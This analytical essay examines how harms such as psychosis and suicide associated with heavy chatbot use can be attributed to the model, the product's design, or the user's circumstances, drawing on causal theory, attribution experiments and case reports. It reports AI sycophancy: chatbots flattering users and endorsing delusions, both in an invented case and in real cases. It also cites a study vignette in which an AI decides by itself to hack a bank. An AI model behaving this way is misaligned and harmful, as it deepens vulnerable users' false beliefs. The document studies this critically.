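# Attributing harm to an AI model, to the product built on it, or to the conditions around the user

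## The question and the three places a harm can be put

Some people who talked to an AI chatbot for hours a day, over weeks or months, have lost touch with reality, withdrawn from everyone else they knew, or died by suicide. Attributing these harms means deciding what produced them. People attribute them to the AI system and what it wrote, to the company's choices in building and selling a product around that system, or to the person's life at the time, which often included illness, isolation or a lack of care. Families, companies, psychiatrists and courts disagree about these cases, partly because the evidence is limited and partly because they are often answering different questions.

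A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Its replies come from a model, the trained AI system inside it. A company can replace the model without changing the product's name. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, with the newer GPT-5. *Counterfeit Companionship*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, recounts that users who had grown attached to the old model protested.

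A companion app is a chatbot product that a company offers for friendship, romance or role play, such as Replika or Character.AI. But people can use any chatbot as a companion, and most who do seem to use general-purpose ones. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, has the best recent American figures. It found that 27% of online adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

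Rainie and Husser (2026) directed the survey behind the 27% figure, for which the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,031 online adults in May 2026. The sample is decent, but the definition is very broad and counts anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Only a fifth of the group, or about 5% of online adults, had turned to AI when lonely. Using AI as a companion looks more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI this way.

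The numbers are far larger for chatbots in general. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. At that scale, a harm to one user in 100,000 would affect 10,000 people. Many users will also fall ill for reasons unrelated to a chatbot.

### Model, deployment design and surrounding conditions

The model level covers what the trained system writes. The behaviour that comes up most often is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. For example, a user sets out a false belief and the reply praises his insight. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this to training on human preferences. People compare or rate replies, training pushes the model toward the replies they liked, and people tend to like agreement.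 Public Citizen notes that researchers have also seen sycophancy in models before this kind of training, so it can't be the whole explanation. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation are another example at this level. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation got longer.

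Deployment design means the choices a company makes around the model, such as persona, memory, age checks, session limits, crisis referral and marketing. Some companion apps send users who have stopped visiting a notification that their companion is lonely and misses them. Character.AI once marketed its characters as "AI that feels alive". A company could drop the notification or the slogan without retraining the model.

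Surrounding conditions are circumstances of a user's life that exist apart from the product, such as sleep loss and isolation. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, said that even when a chatbot seems to have set off new symptoms, the person has often been staying up all night and cutting off other people. Either habit, he said, can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. Press reports may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia.

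The levels overlap. Sleep loss is a surrounding condition when a night shift or a new baby causes it, but it is partly an effect of the product if the conversation keeps the user up until four in the morning. Harm in long conversations also involves more than one level, since it requires both a model whose safeguards weaken and a product that lets the session continue.

Attributing a harm to a level also doesn't establish who is to blame. OpenAI both trains the model and runs ChatGPT, so for a ChatGPT user the model and the deployment design come from the same company. A small companion app may run on a model that another firm trained, in which case the model and the deployment design come from different companies.

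### Cause, responsibility and remedy

Public argument about these cases tends to treat three questions as one: what caused the harm, who should answer for it, and what should change to prevent the next one. Public Citizen moves between them quickly. Its report attributes eleven suicides to companion products, drawing in part on allegations in families' lawsuits, and calls the products unsafe, defective, and inappropriate for children. It may be right on every count, but evidence that a product contributed to a death does not by itself establish that the maker was at fault, or that keeping children off the product would save the most lives. A company's defenders can also conflate the questions, arguing that the product is blameless because the user was already ill, and that it therefore doesn't need to change.

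The answers can differ, as they did in a dispute over a motor bus in Edwardian London. A Vanguard company bus skidded and knocked down a lamp-post opposite Holborn Town Hall, and the dispute over the repair bill reached the Westminster County Court. According to *Motor Cars and the Law*, a 1909 newspaper report, the judge found that the driver had not been negligent. The company still had to pay, because everyone knew by then that motor buses skidded in the wet, and by running them anyway it was in effect authorising a nuisance. The case then went to appeal.

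Three years earlier, the trade paper Commercial Motor had said that skidding came chiefly from dirty or greasy roads. But in the same article it said that an owner ran his bus at his own legal risk, and it described the tendency to skid as ineradicable for the time being. If that was right, engineers had no quick fix, and the most useful change may have been to clean the streets, which was neither the driver's job nor the company's. So a reader in 1909 could consistently think that the road caused the skid, that the bus company should pay for the harm, and that the street cleaners should prevent the next one.

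People who write about chatbots sometimes make this separation too. In *What we miss when we're missing relationship data*, Fisher condemns AI companies for predatory design decisions, but she also argues that adults who worry about young people's safety online may achieve more by attending to children's offline social lives than by focusing on digital tools alone. Whether she is right is an empirical question that the companies' guilt or innocence would not settle.

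### An invented case

Real cases come with disputed facts and grieving families, so it helps to have an invented one in which the facts are fixed.

A 34-year-old man has been laid off and lives alone. He sleeps four hours a night and takes a stimulant. Over ten weeks he talks to a chatbot for six hours a day, about 420 hours in all. Partway through, he mentions some vans parked outside his building and wonders whether his former employer sent them. The chatbot replies that he has noticed a real pattern and helps him keep a log of the number plates. By the tenth week he is certain that the company is watching him, and no ordinary explanation changes his mind. A hospital admits him with a delusion, which is a false belief that persists despite evidence against it.

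Every level contributed something:

- The model endorsed the belief. Its replies treated a suspicion as a finding, added reasons he had not thought of, and did not suggest that vans park on streets for all sorts of reasons.
- The deployment design kept the conversation going. A memory feature brought the vans back into chats he had opened about something else. Nothing interrupted a six-hour session, and the product never pointed him toward a doctor or a crisis service.
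- The surrounding conditions left him exposed. Losing the job gave him a grievance and empty days. Living alone meant that nobody was there to contradict him. Short sleep and stimulants are both risk factors for psychosis with no chatbot in the picture.

The combination is plausible, since *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with much the same mix of lost sleep, a prescribed stimulant and validating replies.

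The list leaves out how much each item mattered, whether he would have fallen ill without any one of them, and some of the timing. The sleep loss counts as a surrounding condition if he was already sleeping four hours a night before he first opened the chatbot, but some of it belongs to the product if the conversations cut his sleep from seven hours to four. The same goes for his isolation, since a man who lives alone may still have seen friends every week until the chatbot took up his evenings.

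The three questions can also have different answers in his case. A psychiatrist might conclude that sleep loss and the stimulant caused most of the harm. Someone who agreed could still think the company should be held responsible for a product that confirmed a frightened man's suspicions for weeks. A prompt to stop and go to bed might prevent a similar case whether or not they are right, if users heeded it.

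### Why "AI-associated" and not "AI-induced"

Newspapers would call the man's condition "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, typically through delusions or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis, and many of the psychiatrists who write about the subject prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which covers delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. That term leaves open whether one caused the other, whereas "AI-induced" means that the chatbot caused the illness.

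Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident and one of Pierre's co-authors, explained the choice in an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026). He and his colleagues do not know how the psychosis and the chatbot use are related, but he sees at least three possibilities. Heavy use could be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when he is becoming manic, but the showers do not cause the mania. Heavy use could also trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it, or make someone already susceptible fall ill sooner or more severely. The 34-year-old man fits all three descriptions, so a doctor who wrote "AI-induced" on his chart would have picked one of them without the evidence to support it.

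Other authors make similar objections. *Digital Adverse Events* argues that "AI-induced psychosis" implies a stronger causal link than the available evidence supports, and that it leaves out harms such as emotional dependence and social withdrawal. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that even the shorter "AI psychosis" makes an unproven causal claim. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) warns against both labels on conceptual, clinical and social grounds.

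Torous worries instead that giving every psychosis involving a chatbot the same name hides the cases that matter most, those in which the chatbot really did bring on the illness. He and his colleagues distinguish four roles a chatbot can play. As a catalyst, it triggers symptoms in a person with no history of psychosis. As an amplifier, it worsens an existing illness. As a co-author, it encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time. It can also be the object of the delusion, as when a patient comes to believe that the chatbot has supernatural powers. "Induced" properly describes only the catalyst, and Torous thinks such cases are possible but very rare and very hard to prove.

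Not everyone prefers "associated" to "induced." The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* used "AI-Induced Psychosis" in an episode title. Writers can also use "associated" while believing that a chatbot contributed to the psychosis. Pierre and colleagues concluded from their patient's chat logs that the chatbot had clearly helped her delusions to form, but they still put "AI-associated" in their title. The word reflects that they could not establish whether she would have become psychotic anyway.

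Attribution has to begin with that counterfactual and what it means to say that one of several causes produced a harm. The next step is to examine the evidence on a single person in medical records, chat logs and news reports, and then to compare the number of cases across a population with the number that would have occurred anyway. Loneliness needs separate treatment because it may lead people to use chatbots and may also result from using them. Experiments can then help to separate the effects of the model's behaviour from those of the product's design. These steps have to come before asking who should answer for the harm, what proof a court requires, and how blaming the wrong level misdirects safety priorities. The last step is to separate the claims that the evidence already supports from those that need further study.

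## What it means to say that one of several causes produced the harm

Whether the 34-year-old man would have become deluded without the chatbot is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Lawyers use the but-for test for such questions. A factor is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

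A harm can have many but-for causes. If the man would have stayed well with eight hours of sleep a night, and would also have stayed well without the chatbot, then the lost sleep and the chatbot each caused his delusion. Proof that lost sleep, loneliness or the chatbot contributed therefore doesn't rule out the other causes.

### When either cause was enough

The test fails when two causes were each sufficient alone. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest, lightning strikes the same forest, and either would have burned it down. The forest still burns if you take away either one, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the man's case, it would mean that short sleep and stimulants were enough to make him deluded, and so were ten weeks of validating replies. The chatbot company could then truthfully say that he would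 have fallen ill anyway, and so could whoever sold him the stimulant.

A further problem arises when the harm would have happened later anyway. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Nearly everyone thinks that Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. Similarly, the conversations might make a man deluded in week ten when lost sleep and the stimulant would have done so by week fourteen. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) counts a factor as a cause of a disease if, without it, the disease would not have occurred or would have occurred later. By this definition, making a susceptible person ill sooner, which was one of Sarma's possibilities, is a way of causing the illness.

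Overdetermination also affects studies of whole populations. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) explains that comparing exposed and unexposed people can understate how many cases an exposure produced, even in an unbiased study, because the comparison misses people whom the exposure made ill but who would have fallen ill by the end of the study anyway. Gatto and Campbell think this always happens to some extent. A study that found few extra cases of psychosis among chatbot users would therefore be good evidence that chatbots added few cases, but weaker evidence that they contributed to few cases.

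### Sets of causes that are enough together

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a definition of a cause that works better for the forest fire. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes a cause, on his account, as an indispensable member of a group of factors that were together enough to produce the effect. The cause need not be enough by itself, and another group could also have produced the effect. The match belongs to one such group, along with dry wood and oxygen, and the lightning belongs to another. Both groups were complete, so both the match and the lightning count as causes.

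The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman developed a similar model in the 1970s. He called the complete group a sufficient cause and its members component causes, and drew each group as a pie with the components as slices. Rothman and Greenland illustrate the model with a light switch. The light needs power, intact wiring and a working bulb as well as the switch, but people think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change.

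One possible pie for the man contains a genetic predisposition, short sleep, the stimulant, an empty flat, a grievance against his employer, and replies that confirmed his suspicions. These components don't have to act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe someone whose head injury damages his balance and who, many years later, slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are both part of the cause of the fracture. Similarly, the man's redundancy could be part of the cause of his delusion even if it came months before the first conversation.

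Under the model, a chatbot can be a cause of psychosis without being necessary or sufficient for it. Defenders of chatbots often point out that people became psychotic long before chatbots existed, and that hundreds of millions of people use them without becoming psychotic. These facts show only that a chatbot is neither necessary nor sufficient. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though most smokers never get it and some people who never smoke do. Rothman and Greenland point out that most known causes of disease are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that removing one can still prevent many cases.

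### The Halpern-Pearl account

Halpern and Judea Pearl, also a computer scientist, turned these ideas into a formal definition of actual causation, which concerns the causes of a particular event. They represent a situation as a list of variables, with an equation for each one that shows how it depends on the others. A factor counts as a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, the factor and the outcome must both have happened. Second, the outcome must depend on the factor, either in the actual circumstances or after a permitted change to the other variables. Third, the factor must include nothing unnecessary, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause of a fire.

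A simplified version of the man's case has three variables. C is 1 if the chatbot endorsed his belief, I is 1 if he was isolated, and D is 1 if he became deluded. All three are in fact 1.

- If the delusion needed both factors, the equation is D = min(C, I). Setting C to 0 gives D = min(0, 1) = 0, so the chatbot is a but-for cause. The same sum works for isolation.
- If either factor was enough, the equation is D = max(C, I). Setting C to 0 gives D = max(0, 1) = 1, so he becomes deluded anyway and the but-for test fails. But if I is also set to 0, the outcome does depend on C, since max(1, 0) = 1 and max(0, 0) = 0. The original definition permits that adjustment and counts the chatbot as a cause. Isolation qualifies in the same way.

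In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) tightened the rule about adjustments so that other variables may be held fixed at their actual values but not changed. The man really was isolated, so we may not set I to 0. When either factor was enough, the cause is therefore the pair, and the chatbot and the isolation are each only part of a cause. The rule also identifies Suzy's throw as the cause in the Suzy and Billy case, once the model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock didn't hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

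In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts of causation, but he also counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. He derives twelve distinct definitions himself, one of them equivalent to Halpern's latest, and recommends a different one. I don't think this disagreement matters much for chatbot cases. Halpern proves that all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition agree whenever a single factor passes the but-for test, so the choice among them matters mainly when causes are redundant.

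The choice of variables matters more. No one can identify smoking as the cause of a cancer using a model that has no variable for smoking, and Halpern notes that disputes about causes are often disputes about which model to use. A psychiatrist whose model of the man includes sleep, drugs and family history but not what the chatbot wrote cannot find that the chatbot contributed, and a lawyer who leaves out the stimulant cannot find that the stimulant did. The definitions also assume that no variable affects itself through the others. Isolation and chatbot use may well increase each other, so a model of the man would need a separate variable for his isolation each week.

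### Degree of responsibility

Under the original definition, the chatbot is a cause whether the delusion needed both factors or only one. To distinguish these cases, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change from their actual values before the outcome depended on that cause. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

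Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

If the man's delusion needed both the chatbot and the isolation, each scores 1. If either was enough alone, removing one would prevent the delusion only if the other had already been removed, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. If a third factor was also enough alone, each would score 1/3.

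The scores are not shares of the harm, so they need not add up to 1. In the case where the delusion needed both factors, they add up to 2. They also do not measure the size of a contribution, because k is the number of changes, regardless of how large or likely each one is.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to have, given what the agent knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave the agent's intentions and alternatives out of both measures, so neither determines who was morally at fault.

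### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

It seems possible to use percentages to divide a harm between its causes. Suppose researchers follow four large groups of people for a year, and the groups differ only in whether people are isolated and whether they use a sycophantic chatbot. The invented figures below are cases of psychosis per million people.

| | No sycophantic chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
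|---|---|---|
| Not isolated | 10 | 20 |
| Isolated | 30 | 100 |

The isolated chatbot users have 100 cases per million. Without the chatbot they would have 30, so removing it would prevent 70 cases. Without the isolation they would have 20, so removing that would prevent 80. The chatbot therefore accounts for 70% of the cases and isolation for 80%, which adds up to 150%.

The arithmetic is right, but it counts some cases twice. Ten cases would have happened with neither factor. Isolation alone adds 20 and the chatbot alone adds 10, so the group would have 40 cases if the two effects added up. It has 100, and the other 60 come from interaction, meaning that the two causes together produce more harm than the sum of what each adds alone. Removing either factor prevents all 60, so they appear in both the 70 and the 80. Removing both factors prevents 90 cases, which is the total of 150 minus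 the 60 counted twice.

"What percentage was the AI's fault?" then has several defensible answers, depending on what one does with the 60:

- 10%, if the chatbot answers only for the cases it would have added without isolation.
- 30%, if the two factors split the 60 in proportion to their separate effects, which were 10 and 20.
- 40%, if they split the 60 equally.
- 70%, if the chatbot answers for every case that its removal would prevent.

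The data don't favour any of these rules over the others. The 70% is still useful for predicting what would happen if the company fixed the product and nothing else changed. It is also the probability of causation for a randomly chosen member of this group. But the remaining 30% is not the share due to everything else.

Epidemiologists have known for decades that the shares of harm attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer of 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for drinkers, 4 for smokers and 12 for people who do both. Among those who do both, smoking accounts for 75% of cases and alcohol for 67%. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give a similar example with asbestos and smoking, in which 21 of 35 lung cancers needed both. Removing smoking prevents 86% of the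 cases and removing asbestos prevents 71%, although the paper misprints the second figure as 61%. *The causal pie model* uses the example of a household light that needs five things to shine, and calls the result "500% causality".

One case can have several causes, so the shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health estimated that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancer, leaving less than 40% for work. Rothman and Greenland call that reply fallacious because it ignores that a case can have more than one cause. Whether or not the 40% estimate was right, it would be the same mistake to argue that if mental illness explains 80% of chatbot-related deaths, chatbots can explain at most 20%.

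The effect of the chatbot also depends on who is using it. In the table it adds 70 cases per million among isolated people and only 10 among everyone else. Careful studies of each group would produce very different estimates of the danger, and both would be correct. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains and sees the trait in only one will think it is genetic. If another farmer owns only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, he will attribute the trait to diet. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet.

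*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gets a total of 100% by giving weights to classes of causal pies instead of dividing the cases between factors. Applied to the table, this approach would assign 10% to the background, 20% to isolation without the chatbot, 10% to the chatbot without isolation, and 60% to the two together. This summary is accurate, but it doesn't show how much of the 60% to attribute to the company.

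Even the figure of 60 assumes that the groups are comparable and that neither factor ever protects anyone. It is also a minimum, because if either factor alone would have been enough to make 5 of the 100 people ill, the same table implies that 65 needed both.

### Why people name one cause

People rarely list every cause of an event in ordinary speech. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, mentions a story about a fatal car accident that involves more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs. Nobody would recite all the causes when asked why the man died. Picking out one or two is called causal selection.

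The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people pick out free, deliberate human acts and abnormal events as causes, and treat the rest as background conditions. A forest fire needs oxygen, but people blame the match because oxygen is always there. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe developed the point about abnormality. An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule about how people or things ought to behave.

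*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) analyses an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser that shows how a rule can affect people's judgments about who caused a problem. A professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk. Assistants are allowed to take pens and professors are not. Later the receptionist needs a pen and there are none left. The shortage would not have happened unless both had taken one, but participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem. When the story was changed so that the professor broke no rule, participants were less inclined to blame him and more inclined to blame the assistant.

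*MoCa* (2023) lists other influences on which cause people select. They tend to choose actions over omissions and later events over earlier ones, and they are more likely to blame a machine that malfunctions than one that works as it should.

In chatbot cases, the rare cause and the cause that broke a rule can be different, which may explain some of the disagreement about these cases. Using a chatbot is now ordinary and a predisposition to psychosis is rare, so someone who looks for the rare cause will attribute the harm to the man's illness. Someone who looks for the broken rule will attribute it to the chatbot, because a product should not tell a frightened person that his former employer is watching him. The two could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every number in the table.

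### Experiments on blaming an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people make this choice when one candidate is an AI. The participants were British and American, with 50 in the first study and about 160 in each of the others. Everyone read a story in which a user and a general-purpose AI each played a part in a theft from hundreds of bank accounts. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 for how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution, which is close to a but-for question.

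In the first study, Brown asked the AI to make money quickly, and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, participants rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the loss. The later studies varied who decided what, swapped the roles, added a careless developer, and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. The table gives the average ratings for causing the loss.

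| Story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 | 56 | |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | |
| Human orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
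| AI chooses to hack, developer skipped safety tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Human orders the hack, AI has two parts | 89 | language model 52, tool 57 | |
| AI chooses to hack, AI has two parts | 25 | language model 69, tool 78 | |

When the AI had the agency to choose the method itself, its rating rose from 62 to 80 and Brown's fell from 82 to 51. Letting the AI choose the goal as well barely changed the ratings. Swapping the roles showed that people also judge humans and AIs differently for the same conduct. A human who chose to hack the bank was rated 93, compared with 80 for an AI that did the same.

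Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool had an odder effect. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model, by 78 to 69, perhaps because the tool was closer to the theft. When Brown had ordered the hack, the two parts scored about the same. Carro and Lagnado also report that the split lowered the AI's rating from 80 to 69, but 69 is the language model's score alone. The two parts average about 74, and the tool scored almost as high as the undivided AI. Brown's rating changed more clearly, falling from 51 to 25 although he had done nothing different.

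These ratings do not simply follow the but-for test. When Brown ordered the hack and the AI had two parts, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without any one of the three, with ratings of 20, 21 and 19. But they rated Brown at 89 for causing the loss and rated the two parts at 52 and 57.

It is unclear how far the results apply to psychological harm, because Brown was never the victim and the stories contained nothing like illness or isolation. The comparisons involving the developer or the split AI also use people recruited for different studies, and the fall in Brown's rating from 51 to 38 when a developer appeared is only just statistically significant.

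Participants in those studies could give everyone a high score. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had 199 American mock jurors divide 100% of the fault between a victim, a user, the company deploying an AI, and the AI itself. Each judged two accidental harms, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. Just over a third gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

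Three jurors had given identical answers about the manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another spread it roughly in proportion across the other three. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the company to 30%. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, jurors moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. Most of this shift was consistent with raising all the remaining shares in proportion, but in 26 answers the jurors moved more than that. People who agree on how a harm came about can still divide the blame very differently, and a rule about who can be given a share can increase the victim's.

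### Bias or a guide to what can be changed

Based on results like these, someone could object that causal selection, which means singling out one of several causes, is just bias. On this view, the facts determine the set of causes, and a speaker who names one of them adds only their own prejudices about machines, companies or sick people.

The usual reply is that people name the causes that are useful to know. *About Norms and Causes* observes that gravity helps break a dropped glass, but that a cause is worth mentioning only if we can act on it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) similarly proposes that a speaker picks the cause that would best help a listener control the outcome.

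The best evidence for the reply is that the preference for abnormal causes reverses when the causal structure changes. A simple prejudice against unusual things would not reverse in this way. Several experiments have found that people name the abnormal factor when an outcome needed both factors, and the normal one when either was enough. That makes sense if they are looking for the factor that usually makes the difference. Suppose isolation is common and sycophantic chatbots are rare. If the harm needs both, adding a chatbot will often cause it, because the isolation is usually there already. If either is enough, adding a chatbot will often make no difference, because the isolation is usually there already, so isolation is the better cause to name.

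But the reply does not explain all the experimental results. Blaming a human more than an AI for the same act could be useful, since humans respond to blame. It is much harder to see the use of halving Brown's rating because the AI was described as two parts. The new description gave nobody a new way to prevent the theft. If anything, participants given that description thought the theft less likely without Brown, rating it 31 instead of 41.

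Causal selection means picking out one of several causes as the one that produced the harm. It is partly a guide to what can be changed, though wording can distort it. Even when it works well, the answer depends on what the speaker is able to change. A psychiatrist may say that a man fell ill because he stopped sleeping, while an engineer may say it was because an AI model flattered him. Both may believe that he would have stayed well if he had kept sleeping or if the model had not flattered him.

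## Judging a single case from records, chat logs and news reports

Investigators can't observe whether someone would have stayed well without the chatbot, so they have to judge from medical notes, chat logs and relatives' memories. People who only read the news have much less to go on. One of the best documented cases is a patient whom Pierre and colleagues call Ms. A.

Ms. A was 26 and worked in medicine. She took an antidepressant, venlafaxine, and a stimulant, methylphenidate, for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but she had never been psychotic. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she started using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. She asked it some mundane questions and others about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, including whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She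 stayed up another night with the chatbot and became increasingly convinced that he had. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and delusional.

She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the two earlier medicines. She also started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, short of sleep after air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her. She spent three more days in hospital.

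### The timeline and earlier symptoms

An investigator first establishes when heavy use began, when the first symptom appeared, and when sleep, medicines, drugs or circumstances changed. The chatbot is more likely to have mattered if the symptoms followed the heavy use, and more likely still if details of the belief appeared in the chatbot's replies before the user's messages. It is less likely to have mattered if the person was sleepless, elated or suspicious before opening the app, because an emerging illness can itself keep someone typing all night.

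The timing of events in Ms. A's case gives some evidence that the chatbot contributed and some that her condition beforehand did. Her conviction grew during the conversation, but she had lost sleep before she sent the first message, and she may already have had the idea that she was supposed to find something. A retelling can easily obscure this order. The article from UCSF, her doctors' own university, says she became delusional "after several sleepless days and heavy chatbot use", but doesn't say that the lost sleep came first.

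The timeline also needs to be detailed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that the danger rarely appears at a single tipping point. A medical record that begins on the day of admission omits most of that drift.

The next step is to check whether the user had symptoms before using the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues suspect that some people whom the media describe as previously healthy had problems that a careful clinical history would have found. These might include an undiagnosed mood disorder, heavy caffeine or cannabis use, a family history of psychosis, or a long-standing belief in the paranormal. If a clinician took a history, relatives confirmed it, and it showed no earlier problems, we can be more confident that the chatbot helped to start the illness. Earlier symptoms lower that confidence,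 but the chatbot may still have made an existing illness worse. Ms. A had no earlier psychosis and no reported family history of it, though she described a long-standing tendency to "magical thinking".

### Rival causes

For each rival cause, an investigator should ask whether it was strong enough to produce the illness alone and whether it came at the right time. Ms. A's case had at least two good candidates, lost sleep and a stimulant. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist not involved in her case, said that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause, but that its replies seemed to reinforce her beliefs while she was sleep-deprived and emotionally vulnerable. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, a letter to the journal that published the case, Jutla also argued that the problem lay less in the safety of individual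 products than in the whole "AI" paradigm around them.

We can be more confident that a chatbot caused harm when doctors have looked for the other usual causes and not found them. A Danish case comes close to meeting this standard. A man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT. Over the following weeks, he became convinced that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs. He took no drugs, his physical tests were normal, and he generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. The psychiatrists who wrote up his case agreed with him that this would not have happened without ChatGPT.

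That is better evidence than Ms. A's case provides, but it is not proof. He was finishing a thesis while both his parents were newly ill and another close relative was dying, and his family remembered a trip on which he was elated and slept less than usual. Mania also often begins at about his age without an obvious trigger.

### Stopping and resuming use

Drug researchers call stopping a suspect medicine "dechallenge" and restarting it "rechallenge". Similarly, if symptoms fade when a person stops using the chatbot and return when they resume, confidence that the chatbot caused them should rise a lot, as long as nothing else changed. If the symptoms fade while use continues, that confidence should fall.

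When a person stops or resumes using a chatbot, something else nearly always changes too. During Ms. A's first hospital stay, her doctors gave her antipsychotics and a medicine to help her sleep, tapered her venlafaxine and withheld her stimulant. Any of these could have helped. Before her relapse, she had stopped taking the antipsychotic, gone back on venlafaxine and the stimulant, resumed using ChatGPT and lost sleep. The case report doesn't say when she returned to ChatGPT, so it isn't clear how long she used it again without becoming ill.

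ChatGPT had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, and they count this in favour of its role being more coincidental. The relapse is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot played a smaller part, even though it first looks like evidence against the chatbot. The evidence is weak because the first episode may have left her with a belief that needed less encouragement to return.

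The Danish patient kept writing to ChatGPT on the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs, yet his symptoms eased within days. That should lower confidence that the replies were sustaining his illness. But he later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out.

### The complete log

Most other exposures leave no record comparable to a chat log. The log can show who introduced each idea, whether the chatbot pushed back, and whether the user told it how to behave. Confidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm should rise if it added new elements to a delusion or talked the user out of doubts, and fall if it mostly disagreed or the user had to push hard for each endorsement.

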